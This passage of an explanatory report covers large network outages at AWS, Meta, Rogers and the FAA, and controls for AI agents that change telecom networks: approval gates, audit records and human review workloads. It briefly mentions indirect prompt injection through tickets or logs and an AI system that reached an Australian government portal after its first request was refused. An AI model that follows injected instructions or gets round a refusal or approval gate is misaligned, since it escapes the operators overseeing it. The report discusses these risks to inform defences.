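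Meta now tests proposed routing policies on an emulated network covering several regions before it accepts the code. Meta (2024) says the emulation detects loops, lost connections and other unsafe results. Meta also checks the real equipment before and after an upgrade, and keeps monitoring each device after it passes. These checks use different evidence from the emulation, so they have a better chance of catching its mistakes.

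Timing faults like the one at AWS need a method other than ordinary testing, because engineers might run a test a million times without producing the order of events that triggers the fault. After the outage, AWS built a formal model, a mathematical description of the system that a program can search for any sequence of steps leading to a forbidden state. The original design turned out to be correct, but later code changes had introduced the race, so a model made at the start and never updated would not have prevented the outage.

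AWS used its AI assistant, Amazon Q, to help build the model and compare it with the production code. The assistant found differences that had led to the race condition, as well as others that were deliberate simplifications in the model. When engineers asked it to analyse the logs, it identified a failure at 11:49:33 p.m., more than a minute after the outage began. This failure was a symptom of the outage rather than its cause, but it helped the engineers narrow their search. They had a validated fix by 22 October and installed it in one region on 24 October and in every region by 28 October.

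### Limiting what one action can reach

Because any checker will miss some faults, operators also need to limit the damage. *Backbone Change Management* (Subraveti, 2025) reports that Meta's backbone scheduler restricts how many operations can run at once within a group of devices. The scheduler also simulates whether the remaining links can carry the expected traffic. A limit on each job is not enough, because separate jobs can conflict. In an earlier incident, separate maintenance work took out two of three fibre paths at the same time, and the network lost a significant amount of traffic. The system now checks for such conflicts two weeks ahead.

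Meta makes more than a million backbone operations a year, with people involved in less than 0.5% of them, and Subraveti reports no major incidents. This is good evidence that extensive automation can work on a large network. But 0.5% of a million is still 5,000 operations, and Subraveti says that explaining the system's decisions remains a major challenge.

The part of Meta's backbone that joins its data centres consists of eight parallel networks, called planes, each with its own controller. A failure or software update in one plane should not affect the others. This separation helps only if no single command can affect every plane, and the 2021 command disconnected the whole backbone. Limits on what a command can affect must also cover commands that are not supposed to change anything, since the 2021 command was only meant to assess capacity.

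Isolation also wastes capacity. *Express Lane to Efficiency and Reliability* (Iqbal, Neganov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which eight planes can carry 38 terabits per second in total, but the weakest can carry only 3. If the planes must share traffic equally, the total is limited to 8 × 3 = 24 terabits per second. Taking the weakest plane out of service raises the limit to 35, because each of the other seven can carry at least 5. Meta now lets its software divide traffic unequally among the planes. This uses the capacity better, but the decision spans all eight planes, so an error in it could affect them all.

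AWS is making a similar trade-off. It used one DNS plan for a whole region to make capacity easier to manage, so one bad update could affect all of it. It is now dividing DynamoDB into cells, each with its own DNS name and management system. The division will not be complete until customers update their software. AWS also said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, which should stop a faulty checker from removing too much healthy equipment.

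### Going slowly and stopping early

In a staged rollout, engineers apply a change to a few devices, watch the results and continue if nothing has gone wrong. Meta divides its data-centre switches into phases by role and hardware type. If more than a set share of the switches in a phase, such as 5%, fail their health checks, the rollout stops automatically. Wider monitoring can also pause the rollout if traffic suffers in a data centre or region even though the individual switches look healthy.

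Small trials miss uncommon faults. If a change breaks 1% of devices at random, a first group of 20 has an 82% chance of containing no broken device. A 5% threshold would probably never stop that rollout, which would break about 200 devices in a fleet of 20,000. Meta's grouping by hardware helps when the fault affects one model, because the failures appear together. It does not help much when a fault depends on rare timing. AWS ran the same DNS design in every region, and the race condition could have happened in any of them.

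Some changes also bypass the rollout system. Meta has set up a programme to find large-scale changes that people or software make through less protected routes and bring them under common rules. An operator that strictly checks an AI agent's changes needs to do the same for changes made by its engineers' scripts and its suppliers' tools.

Having too many health checks also causes problems. Subraveti describes an update to access lists that could not proceed because of an unrelated hardware fault. Meta responded by supplementing a basic set of checks with others designed for each type of work. This should reduce false alarms, but it also means keeping many more checks correct.

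Stopping the automation can be safer than letting it continue. At 5:38 a.m. on the day of the outage, AWS finished disabling its DNS automation worldwide, before engineers knew exactly how the race condition worked. Other regions kept their last good addresses. Those regions could no longer add capacity automatically, but AWS plans capacity weeks or months ahead, so it could wait. A similar freeze would suit a network whose last settings still work, but in Virginia, freezing the system before the repair would have preserved the empty DNS record.

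### Rolling back without the network

Many routers can undo a change automatically. The engineer applies a new configuration temporarily, and the router restores the old one unless the engineer confirms the change within a few minutes. The router therefore recovers even if the new settings cut off the engineer's access.

Elegant Network's *How to Not Cut Off The Branch You're Sitting On* warns that the damage may appear only after the timer expires, because updates take time to spread through a backbone. Elegant Network believes this happened at Meta, although Meta's report does not confirm it. A longer timer catches more delayed faults but leaves the network in a bad state for longer when a fault appears immediately. Confirmation should also depend on tests of customers' services, since an automated system could otherwise confirm a change because the router still responds.

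Rollback software also needs testing on systems that are already damaged. AWS's rollback pointer worked in ordinary updates but blocked every repair once the active plan was missing. AWS also promised to add a test of how its server-management program recovers after losing its database, and to better limit incoming work when queues grow.

For the worst failures, engineers need access that does not depend on the broken network. Meta (2022) describes BellJar, a system that tests for such dependencies. It gives a team virtual machines with all network traffic blocked, then restores only the services the team says it needs for recovery. If the recovery procedure fails, it has an undeclared dependency. Teams can repeat the test with each new software version before releasing it.

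These tests found that a routine programming language update had made recovery tools depend on obscure services. Access checks had also tied some emergency tools to Meta's web servers. Meta has been changing many tools to accept numerical addresses, so engineers can use them when DNS is down. BellJar tests for the kind of dependency that slowed recovery from the 2021 outage, though Meta does not present it as a direct response to that outage.

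Meta later needed these tools in a real emergency. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes how a faulty update to the program that schedules Meta's software made it stop jobs that should have kept running. One of those jobs stored data that the scheduler itself needed, so the scheduler failed too, and engineers could not use it to reverse the update. The staged rollout had confined the fault to one data centre, and the engineers moved users elsewhere. They then used BellJar's emergency tools to start a temporary copy of the scheduler with the faulty code disabled.

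Most users noticed only a short interruption. Meta already had software to track such circular dependencies, but this one had still arisen. Lopreiato and colleagues also found that engineers seldom use emergency tools because large outages are rare, so their team now holds regular, mandatory recovery drills.

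## Rogers in 2022 and US air traffic control in 2026: approved changes that brought networks down

Software made the changes that disrupted AWS in 2025, but people planned and made the changes in the two outages below, and AI caused neither. On 8 July 2022, engineers at the Canadian operator Rogers deleted a filter from their routers, and more than 12 million customers lost service. On 13 November 2026, a technician installed a device at a radio site in Arkansas, and the US government had to stop takeoffs across the country. In both cases, the people in charge had judged the work low-risk.

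### How one deleted filter stopped the Rogers network

Rogers ran its mobile and fixed services over a single core network. Distribution routers linked this core to the access networks that serve customers. Rogers was weeks into a seven-phase upgrade of the core, and the outage came during the sixth phase, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent report for Canada's telecoms regulator.

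The routers used BGP to learn routes to the rest of the internet and Open Shortest Path First (OSPF) to share routes within Rogers' network. The internet has far more routes than any one company's network, so operators let only selected routes pass from BGP into OSPF. The standard configuration of Rogers' distribution routers allowed internet routes into OSPF, but a policy filter blocked them. The engineers deleted this filter to tidy the configuration.

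They made the change on the first distribution router at 4:43 a.m. Eastern time. Full internet routing tables then entered OSPF, and the core routers ran out of memory and processing power. The first ones began failing within two minutes, and by 4:58 none could handle traffic. Spare core routers did not help because the excess routes reached them too.

Two simple limits could have prevented the crash. One caps the number of routes a core router will accept, and the other caps the number a distribution router may pass from BGP into OSPF. Rogers had set neither limit, although the industry had recommended both after similar mistakes elsewhere.

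Because Rogers' home internet and mobile services shared a core, customers who lost their home internet couldn't fall back on their Rogers phones. Many also couldn't reach emergency services, because their phones stayed with base stations that were still transmitting. Xona Partners regard the shared core as a common design choice rather than a flaw.

### Fourteen hours to find the cause

Rogers' management network depended on the core too, so engineers lost remote access to the routers and their error logs. The operations centre had no backup link through another company. Most staff also relied on Rogers phones, and almost five hours passed before the company sent competitors' SIM cards to remote sites.

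The engineers had made several changes that night, so it was hard to decide which one to reverse. They first concentrated on the core routers, where the failure was visible, instead of the distribution routers that were flooding them. They took about 14 hours to find the cause. Rogers had not set up automatic rollback on these routers, although Xona Partners are unsure whether it would have helped.

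### How the risk rating fell from high to low

Rogers first rated the upgrade "High" risk. Later changes in the series were "Medium", and the one that caused the outage was "Low". Xona Partners confirm that Rogers' algorithm lowered the rating because earlier changes had succeeded. Because of the low rating, the engineers did not have to test the deletion in a laboratory, get approval from senior colleagues or put it through extra scrutiny. Normal industry practice is to treat a change to this kind of filter as high-risk and require a laboratory test.

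Five successful phases do provide some evidence, mainly about the team and its procedures. Suppose Rogers had thought it equally likely that the team was careful, with a 1% chance of breaking something in each phase, or careless, with a 20% chance. A careful team would complete five clean phases 95% of the time (0.99⁵), and a careless one 33% of the time (0.8⁵). After five successes, the probability that the team is careless falls from 50% to

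0.33 / (0.33 + 0.95) = 26%.

The successes provide no such evidence about the filter. Suppose the engineers had put the chance that deleting it would flood the core at 10%. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × P(five successes if the filter is essential) / P(five successes if it is not).

The core crashed within minutes of the deletion, so no earlier phase can have tested what would happen without the filter. Past success is evidence against a hazard only if the hazard could have caused a failure. The five successes were equally likely whether or not the filter was essential, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance of a flood is still 10%.

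Even if all the phases had been alike, five successes would be too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 45%, by the calculation used earlier for Aether. A good record also does not reduce the damage that a failure would cause. Operators can score the likelihood of a failure separately from how much of the network it could affect, and require a test for any change that could affect the whole core, however unlikely a failure seems.

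### Extending an agent's authority on its record

Operators that give AI agents more freedom in stages, as Orange proposes, could repeat Rogers' mistake. Suppose an agent has changed handover offsets 3,000 times without causing harm. By the rule of three, such changes probably cause harm less than 0.1% of the time. The operator then lets the agent edit route filters. Its record may show that it follows instructions and checks its results, but it doesn't show what happens when the agent removes a filter that other equipment depends on.

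Keeping separate records for each type of action, and starting each new type under full checks, is safer but takes much more testing. If an agent can perform 20 types of action, showing that each has a rate of harm below 1% takes about 300 cases without harm per type, or 6,000 in all. Rakuten Mobile's proposed tiered checks treat unfamiliar actions similarly.

It is hard to decide which actions count as the same type. Rogers' six phases belonged to the same project and affected the same network, so the rating algorithm may have grouped them together. A better test is whether two actions can fail in the same way. Judging this usually requires an engineer who understands what each setting does.

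### What Rogers changed

After the outage, Rogers set overload limits on its core and distribution routers. These limits are probably its most valuable change, because they work even if every earlier check has missed the error. Rogers also built a separate management network, bought backup connections from other providers and gave everyone on its incident teams SIM cards from other operators.

Rogers's new risk algorithm would have rated the deletion "High" and required stricter audits and approvals. A laboratory test can still lower a change's rating. Such a test is better evidence than the success of an earlier phase because it tests the change itself, but the laboratory has to resemble the live network. Xona Partners consider that hard and say only experience will show how well the algorithm works. They also advise Rogers to keep auditing its new automation tools, because faulty automation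 or poor data could cause another outage.

Rogers planned to spend $261 million on a separate core for its mobile network. That work was unfinished when Xona Partners did its assessment. In a letter to Rogers, *Telecom* (2024), the CRTC wrote that the company had addressed the cause of the outage and had confirmed that it had implemented all the measures, including Xona Partners' further recommendations.

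After an earlier outage, in April 2021, Rogers strengthened its mobile network but did not fully extend the improvements to the core that carried its traffic. One lesson from that outage did help in 2022, when engineers reconnected phones gradually so that millions of them would not overload the network by registering at once.

### One device in Arkansas

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, uses a network that carries radio calls and radar data to its control centres. The contractor L3Harris owns and operates this network and has been replacing its copper lines with fibre. As part of this work, it installs devices that connect older equipment to the newer parts of the network. The devices are made by Juniper Networks, a subsidiary of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). Officials call them routers, although *CEO Antonio Neri Says HPE Circuit To Packet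 Device Worked ‘As Configured’* (Burke, 2026) reports that HPE's chief executive calls them a simpler kind of bridge.

On 21 October 2026, an L3Harris technician tried and failed to install one of these devices at a remote radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. He returned on 13 November and had trouble again. According to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress that the main fibre line had a fault the technician did not know about, which kept the device from configuring itself properly. The technician "ultimately forced it through", and a flood of messages spread into the network over a backup copper line.

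The FAA measured about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to its statement in AviationPros' *Texas Router Installed by L3Harris Probed in FAA Ground Stop Investigation*. That is 200 to 250 a second, a modest load for modern equipment. But The Korea Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* (2026) reports that the network still contained Cisco routers made in 2001, which the FAA says were due for replacement in 2006.

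Radio and radar signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft at high altitude. At times the problem affected both main and backup lines, according to WHDH's *FAA leader to face Congress*. The FAA stopped departures nationwide from 3:54 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time. Some radio and radar connections kept working, and the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) reports more than 18,000 cancellations over three days, though not all resulted directly from the stop.

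The outage also involved a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where L3Harris had replaced the device about three weeks earlier. When the El Dorado device came on, the Amarillo equipment also began flooding the network, according to International Business Times UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt*. The network became stable after L3Harris blocked both sites. The FAA then switched off the broadcast function on about 60 similar devices as a precaution, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. It remains unclear why the Amarillo device also flooded the network.

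### Different accounts of the cause

Bedford blamed a bad installation and an improper configuration. The next day, 2 December, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told the Senate that L3Harris had configured the device in a way that created a "loop of data", according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*. He emphasised the fibre fault less than Bedford had. According to AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*, he also blamed the device's placement in the network but said the equipment was not defective.

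L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent change from copper to fibre. Hindustan Times' *FAA contractor blames routers' ‘incompatibility’ for nationwide ground stop* quotes the company's statement that it has asked the manufacturer to modify its software. HPE said the next day that it had received no such request. In its view, the device worked as L3Harris had configured it, with multicasting enabled even though the site did not need it. Multicasting sends the same message to many recipients. Jalopnik's *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems That Ground Stopped An Entire Country* reports that the feature was on by default.

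All of them have something at stake, since L3Harris and HPE could lose business and Duffy is asking Congress for $50 billion, partly to replace the L3Harris network. But their accounts overlap more than the dispute suggests. A device can follow its configuration exactly and still send more messages than an older router can handle, which L3Harris could reasonably call an incompatibility. The fibre fault and the loop could also both have happened, if the fault pushed traffic onto a backup path where the loop then formed. The clearest disagreement is over the remedy. L3Harris wants new software, while HPE's account implies that a different configuration would have been enough.

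Cisco's own analysis supports HPE on this point. The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, published after the hearings, reports that Cisco found the two types of router could work together if integrated properly, and that L3Harris prolonged the disruption by detecting the instability late. Cisco made the old routers, so it is not neutral either. The explanation may still change. Bedford's account came from a preliminary analysis, and MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that on 2 December Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate both L3Harris's management and the FAA's oversight.

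### Why 68 good installations were not enough

L3Harris had installed at least 68 of these devices without trouble, and Maria Cantwell asked at the Senate hearing why this one had caused such a large disruption. By the same calculation as before, 68 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 4.3%, or about one in 23. L3Harris expects to convert more than 3,600 routers, according to FedScoop. Even at a failure rate of one in 1,000, three or four of those conversions would be expected to fail, and there would be a 93% chance of seeing no failures in the first 68.

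L3Harris would need about 10,800 installations without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 3,600. It plans to make only a third as many, so its record will never be long enough to show that the programme is safe. The FAA therefore has to rely on tests of each new situation and on limits to what one installation can disrupt.

Each successful installation may even have increased the risk. If the devices can react to one another's broadcasts, as events in Amarillo suggest, every new one adds more possible interactions. Ten devices form 45 pairs, and 69 form 2,346. The first installations could not have revealed a problem that occurs only with many devices on the network.

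The failed attempt on 21 October was a good reason to test the line and reconsider the risk. It was more relevant than the successes elsewhere because it involved the same site and type of device. The site was minor but had an important connection to the rest of the network. Duffy told senators that his department had expected work at such a remote site to have "limited to no impact" on the country's airspace, which was why the work took place on a busy Friday afternoon. The FAA usually schedules work at major facilities for the night.

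An AI agent that retries a command until the equipment accepts it could make the same mistake as the technician, and much faster. An operator can guard against this by suspending the approval after a failed attempt until someone has explained the failure.

### What a digital twin would have needed

A digital twin could have predicted the disruption only if it included the conditions that caused it. The table depends on Bedford's account and HPE's description of the multicasting feature being broadly correct.

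| What the twin needed to include | Could engineers have known it beforehand? |
|---|---|
| The true state of the fibre | Probably, by testing the line after the failed attempt |
| The copper backup path | Yes, from the network's records |
| The new devices' broadcast behaviour | Yes, from their configuration and a laboratory test |
| The old equipment's limits | Probably, by overloading spare equipment in a laboratory |
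| Reactions between devices at different sites | Perhaps, by running several new and old devices together |

A twin built from records would probably have shown the fibre as healthy, but engineers could still have used it to simulate a fault they didn't know about. They could have tested the installation with the main line working, dead or unstable, and with the backup line working or dead. At three minutes each, those six runs would have taken 18 minutes. One run with an unstable line might still miss the fault, since a line can be unstable in many ways.

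The old equipment's limits are harder to model. A formal model such as Batfish can't show how many connection attempts a 25-year-old router can handle, and an emulated router on a modern server may handle a flood that would overwhelm the original hardware. L3Harris would probably have needed a laboratory with real equipment of both generations. It has a laboratory in Florida, where investigators examined the devices after the outage. Federal officials later pressed the company on whether it had fully vetted the setup in El Dorado, according to The Wall Street Journal.

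The Rogers outage would have been much easier to predict. The routers' configurations contained both the filter and the rule that let internet routes through without it. By comparing snapshots from before and after the filter was deleted, as Aether does, engineers could have seen a huge increase in the number of routes inside the network. They could have recognised the danger without knowing the core routers' exact memory limit. But an accurate twin can't help if a low risk rating lets a change skip testing on it.

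No model will include every interaction, so operators also need limits that don't depend on predictions. The FAA's network could cap connection attempts from each site, much as Rogers now caps routes. Software could also block a site that exceeds its cap, as L3Harris eventually did at El Dorado and Amarillo. But blocking a site cuts off its radio or radar, and during the AWS outage, automated health checks removed healthy equipment. The software would need a limit on how many sites it may block before a person decides what to do next.

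## TM Forum's controls for AI agents: who may authorise a machine's action

People approved the work that brought down Rogers' network and disrupted US air traffic control. When AI agents propose the changes, operators have to decide whether an engineer, another program or the agent itself may approve them. At the end of September 2026, TM Forum, the association behind the autonomy levels, urged operators moving AI into production to limit agents' authority and verify their actions (Daws, *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents*, 2026).

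Operators need both to set limits on an agent and to verify its actions. Without verification, an operator cannot know whether the agent kept to its limits. Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, asks how much freedom operators can safely give an agent if they cannot prove what it did, why it did it or whether it stayed within its boundaries.

### A certificate for the organisation

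In early October, TM Forum and the consultancy Accenture launched a Trustworthy AI Governance Certification. It is meant to measure an operator's maturity, workforce readiness and operational accountability, according to TelecomTV's *What's up with… TM Forum, Etisalat, telco capex*. Guy Lupo, who leads TM Forum's work on trustworthy AI, wants "continuous, verifiable evidence" behind every principle. The launch also includes training, guidance and a way for operators to compare themselves with their peers. TelecomTV reports no pass marks or tests, so it is unclear what an operator would have to demonstrate.

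All three are qualities of the organisation, so an operator could have trained staff and clear responsibilities and still give an agent the wrong limit. TM Forum's Level 4 validations have a similar gap because they do not test the network itself.

The certification comes from a multi-year deal between TM Forum and Accenture, according to Telecompaper's *TM Forum to offer AI trust certification in partnership with Accenture*. Accenture also advises companies on adopting AI, and its head of responsible AI has joined TM Forum's AI and Data mission board. The certificate would be more convincing if the assessor had nothing to sell to operators.

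### What the demonstrations stopped

In June 2026, TM Forum's members showed two joint projects that give more detail on how to control an agent. One covers who is acting, what they may do, and what happened. TM Forum's *If you cannot trust the agent, you cannot scale autonomy* describes the project's approach as identity, policy, observability and evidence. Only approved agents can operate, software checks every action against policy, and the operator keeps evidence of critical decisions.

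The other controls depend on each agent having its own identity. If five agents share one login and one of them deletes a filter, the log does not show which agent did it. Fierce Network's *NGMN* quotes the operators' alliance as warning that agents without identities may be uncertified, unapproved and untraceable. The alliance does not know how many operators have introduced them.

TM Forum's *Turning agentic AI into a safe, scalable operational capability* describes the other project, which puts a person in front of important actions. It works as follows:

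1. The agent chooses a function from a catalogue of approved tools. It cannot open the operator's databases directly.
2. A policy program checks the session as a whole and then each call the agent makes.
3. If the action would change something important, the software looks for a person's confirmation. If there is none, the agent exits without acting.
4. The system writes a permanent record of the agent, the tool, the policy decision, the outcome and a digital fingerprint of the parameters.

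An investigator can use the fingerprint to confirm which parameters the agent used, but only if the operator has also stored the original values. The project's checks also protect business systems, such as those that hold customers' accounts, where a wrong entry is usually easier to reverse than a bad route in the core network.

TM Forum's hackathon in October 2026 worked on the same step, stopping an agent at a limit and passing the decision to a person. Demonstrating this is useful because an agent may exceed a limit that exists only in its written instructions. But a sandbox, an isolated test environment, leaves out much of what makes the step difficult.

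A sandbox may offer the agent only one way to act, but a live network has old scripts, suppliers' tools and emergency logins, any of which might let the agent bypass the gate. Pearce mentions an AI system that got into an Australian government portal after its first request was refused. A more demanding test would be to refuse the agent's request, leave another route open and see whether the agent uses it.

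Stopping an agent partway through a plan can itself cause trouble. If an agent needs five steps to move traffic off a link and reaches its limit after the third, the network is left in a state that nobody planned, and the person who takes over has to understand it quickly. The gate should therefore check the whole plan before the first step, or the plan should be safe to abandon after any step.

A demonstration also uses a sensible limit and an agent that clearly crosses it. The deletion at Rogers, however, changed very little configuration, so a cap on the size of a change would not have stopped it.

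Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone's joint project on network access rules is also a proof of concept, but it comes closer to a demanding test. The companies rehearse each AI-generated rule before it goes live, require a person to approve high-risk changes and roll the rule out gradually. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* reports that they also feed the AI conflicting or incomplete data to find weaknesses in its decisions.

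### Five axes instead of one ladder

Zhang and colleagues propose Network Control Intelligence, a general framework for deciding when a system may change a network. It begins by using five axes to describe any system that helps run a network. One axis is the scale of delegation discussed earlier.

| Axis | What it describes | Lowest rung | Highest rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision logic | How the system forms a decision | D0: fixed rules | D3: plans that compare alternatives |
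| Adaptability | How its behaviour changes over time | A0: people change it by hand | A3: it updates itself continuously within limits |
| Knowledge | What it has to work with | K0: raw measurements | K3: sources across domains, including twins and past incidents |
| Control delegation | Who holds authority | C0: people choose and approve every important action | C4: the network governs itself under stated conditions |
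| Interface | How people and programs communicate with it | I0: commands to one device | I3: conversation, with explanations |

On the delegation axis, C1 is approval of each action, C2 is routine work within guardrails and C3 is wider action under constraints.

Their case against a single autonomy ladder is that systems do not climb all five axes together. These are their own approximate ratings for four systems:

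| System | Decision logic | Adaptability | Knowledge | Delegation | Interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional alarm software | D0 | A0 | K0–K1 | C0–C1 | I1 |
| B4, Google's traffic controller | D1 | A1 | K2 | C2 | I1 |
| BiAn, which ranks likely faulty devices for Alibaba Cloud | D2 | A1 | K3 | C0 | I3 |
| Confucius, which coordinates approved procedures | D3 | A1 | K3 | C2 | I2 |

Adding the numbers into a single score can mislead. BiAn would get 9 and B4 only 7, although BiAn cannot change anything and B4 moves traffic by itself. Zhang and colleagues would object to the sum because a higher rung is not always better. For example, conventional optimisation can be easier to audit than a learned policy, and a strict form for stating an intent can be safer than a conversation.

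They regard TM Forum's levels as a coarse measure of delegation. That is slightly unfair, because the scale separates analysis, decision and execution and applies to one kind of work at a time. Their criticism applies better to averages like Telefónica's and to counts of certifications. TelecomTV reports that Level 4 certifications rose from 15 at six operators to 53 at 20 within about a year. That rise is strong evidence of more delegation but weak evidence that the systems' knowledge kept pace.

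The five axes don't measure harm either, so an operator still needs a record of wrong decisions. They help most by connecting adaptability with delegation. Suppose an operator replaces the language model inside a C2 agent. The agent's authority stays the same, but the evidence supporting it came from the old model. Zhang and colleagues would have the operator rerun earlier tests after any such update, including changes to prompts and reference documents, and lower the agent's authority until it passes.

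### One change request, from ticket to record

The second part of the framework separates proposing a change from committing it. A language model may interpret a request, collect evidence and draft a change, but the authority to commit the change stays outside the model. Zhang and colleagues add that proposals must be checkable by software, that execution must allow monitoring and recovery, and that records must let an auditor trace the whole process.

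For example, an engineer might ask an agent to tidy the routing policy on a distribution router by deleting a filter that looks redundant, a request like the one at Rogers.

1. The agent collects the ticket, the router's configuration, the network map and recent changes, and notes the age of each.
2. The agent writes a proposal. It lists the exact lines to delete, the routers affected and the assumption that nothing depends on the filter. It also gives the expected result, which is no change in the number of internal routes, and the conditions for a rollback.
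3. Validation software checks the format, the operator's policies and the agent's permissions, and tries the change on a digital twin. The twin predicts a huge increase in internal routes, so the software rejects the proposal and returns it with the reason.
4. The agent drafts a smaller change that keeps the filter and removes only a duplicate entry. This version passes.
5. An engineer, or an authorisation process that the operator has already established, approves the new version.
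6. The network controller applies it to one router, compares the number of routes with the prediction and then continues to the next. If the number rises, the controller restores the earlier configuration.
7. The system stores a change record that links the request and the evidence to the test results, the approval, the commands and the outcome.

Step 3 would work even if nobody at the operator had thought to limit the number of routes, because the agent had to write down the result it expected and the twin produced a different one. If the proposal had been only "remove unused filter", the software would have had no expected result to compare with the twin's. But the test has to be compulsory, which it was not at Rogers.

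Keeping commit authority outside the model also limits what an attacker can do. An attacker might hide an instruction in a ticket or log that the agent reads, which is called indirect prompt injection. The agent may then draft a harmful proposal, but the proposal still has to pass the checks. One that looks ordinary could pass them all, so Zhang and colleagues also want to restrict each tool and record the source of every piece of evidence.

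Zhang and colleagues do not think the evidence yet supports giving language-model agents direct end-to-end authority over a live network. Companies have been cautious too. Alex Harmand, a manager at Telefónica, said while discussing a laboratory test of fraud prevention that agents should never be "self-authorizing entities", according to RCR Wireless News' *Telefónica on making Open Gateway APIs agent-ready* (2026). The trade publication Capacity reports that Ericsson tried letting agents make autonomous decisions in operations and then had to build guardrails, and that one of its managers called the attempt "a bit of a step too far".

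The rule against self-authorisation allows a program to act as approver, provided the agent cannot grant its own request or alter that program. In the optical experiment, a digital twin decided which of the agents' proposals could go ahead. The operator chose the twin and gave it that power, and remains responsible for the result. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) describes delegating authority while staying accountable as mainly an organisational problem.

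### Three ways to keep a person in charge

Human oversight can involve quite different jobs. The law may require some form of it, as the next section explains, but an operator has to choose a form its staff can carry out.

| Arrangement | What lets a change take effect | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | An engineer's decision, every time | The engineer has time to understand each proposal |
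| Supervision with power to stop | The software's decision, unless an engineer intervenes | Damage develops more slowly than the engineer reacts |
| Approval of envelopes only | The software's decision, within limits set in advance | The limits suit every situation in which the software may act |

Approval of each action sounds like the safest option, until an operator counts the hours. Suppose agents make 2,000 proposals a day and each takes five minutes to review:

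2,000 × 5 = 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours.

That amounts to 21 engineers working eight-hour shifts and doing nothing else. At the million decisions a day that Rakuten's engineers assumed for a dense national network, the work would take more than 10,000 engineers.

Even 21 engineers would be too few in practice. Seven on each of three shifts can review 84 proposals an hour, and about 83 arrive. But arrivals and review times vary, and under a standard queueing model that treats both as random, the average proposal would wait nearly an hour and a half. If something relevant to each proposal changes about once an hour, as in the earlier example of expired approvals, nearly 60% of the tests would be out of date before anyone read them. An eighth engineer on each shift would cut the average wait to about three minutes. The operator would then need 24 engineers on duty every day, and more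 on the payroll to cover weekends and holidays.

An operator that can spare only ten engineers a day has to cut each review to 2.4 minutes. The change record might not show this, because a hurried approval looks the same as a careful one.

When one or two engineers supervise the software with the power to stop it, the software acts every 43 seconds on average. This suits a handover setting, where the damage is local and shows up over minutes. At Rogers, where the whole core failed within minutes, a supervisor would have had to notice the fault, understand it and act almost at once. The power to stop is more useful in a staged rollout, because the software has to wait between steps.

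If engineers approve only the envelopes, they can spend much longer on each decision. Suppose 40 envelopes cover the 2,000 actions a day, and validating each envelope takes two working days a month. Validation would then take 640 hours a month, compared with 5,000 for reviewing every action. But the risk is more concentrated, because each envelope governs 50 actions a day. An error in one envelope that engineers take a week to notice could produce 350 bad changes.

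Most operators will probably mix the three. Suppose software sends only 5% of proposals to people, who spend 20 minutes on each. Reviewing them takes about 33 hours a day, which is work for five engineers, and the riskiest changes get four times as much attention as before. The weak point is the sorting. Rogers also reserved its careful checks for risky changes, but its algorithm classed the change that caused its outage as low risk.

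### What happens to the reviewers

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to people. Those people have to watch an automatic process that rarely goes wrong, which people struggle to do well for more than about half an hour. When it does go wrong, they must take over in unusual conditions, with skills that have faded from lack of use.

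Reviewing an agent's proposals fits this description closely. Suppose 1% of the 2,000 daily proposals are faulty, and a twin stops 95% of those before anyone sees them. One faulty proposal a day then reaches the 21 reviewers. Each reviewer reads more than 90 proposals a day and sees a faulty one about once in 21 working days. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be right more than 99.9% of the time. If the operator improves the twin, the reviewers see even fewer faults and have less reason to read carefully.

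The US standards institute NIST has a similar concern. Biometric Update reports that NIST lists overuse of human approvals, shared credentials and overly broad access among the poor practices that companies fall back on when they deploy agents, and that it warns of constant fatigue among approvers.

Some of the best recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. Network engineers do different work, and nobody appears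 to have run a comparable study on them, but Meta's mandatory recovery drills are a response to the same kind of problem.

Operators are also cutting jobs. Vodafone Germany plans to remove about 2,300 roles over two financial years while it expands its use of AI, including for analysing network disruptions and developing solutions, according to TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (7-13 Nov 2026)* (2026). Virgin Media O2 plans to cut thousands of jobs, and BT is reducing its headcount. These cuts are company-wide, and Vodafone's plan involves merging sales with customer service, so they don't show how many network engineers will leave.

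The effect on skills could still outlast the savings. Junior engineers tend to learn on simple faults, which an operator would hand to an agent first. An operator that stops hiring junior engineers may have enough experienced reviewers for several years and then struggle to replace them. To maintain skills, it could have engineers diagnose a sample of faults without the agent's answer and practise recovery with the agents switched off. Both take working time that a plan to reduce headcount is unlikely to include.

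### Machine checks against a hurried reviewer

One could reasonably argue that operators should stop relying on hurried people. A program can compare every route before and after a change within minutes. It checks the last proposal of the night as thoroughly as the first, and it can test thousands of possible failures, more than any engineer could picture in five minutes. Meta's largely automatic backbone operations suggest this can work on a large network.

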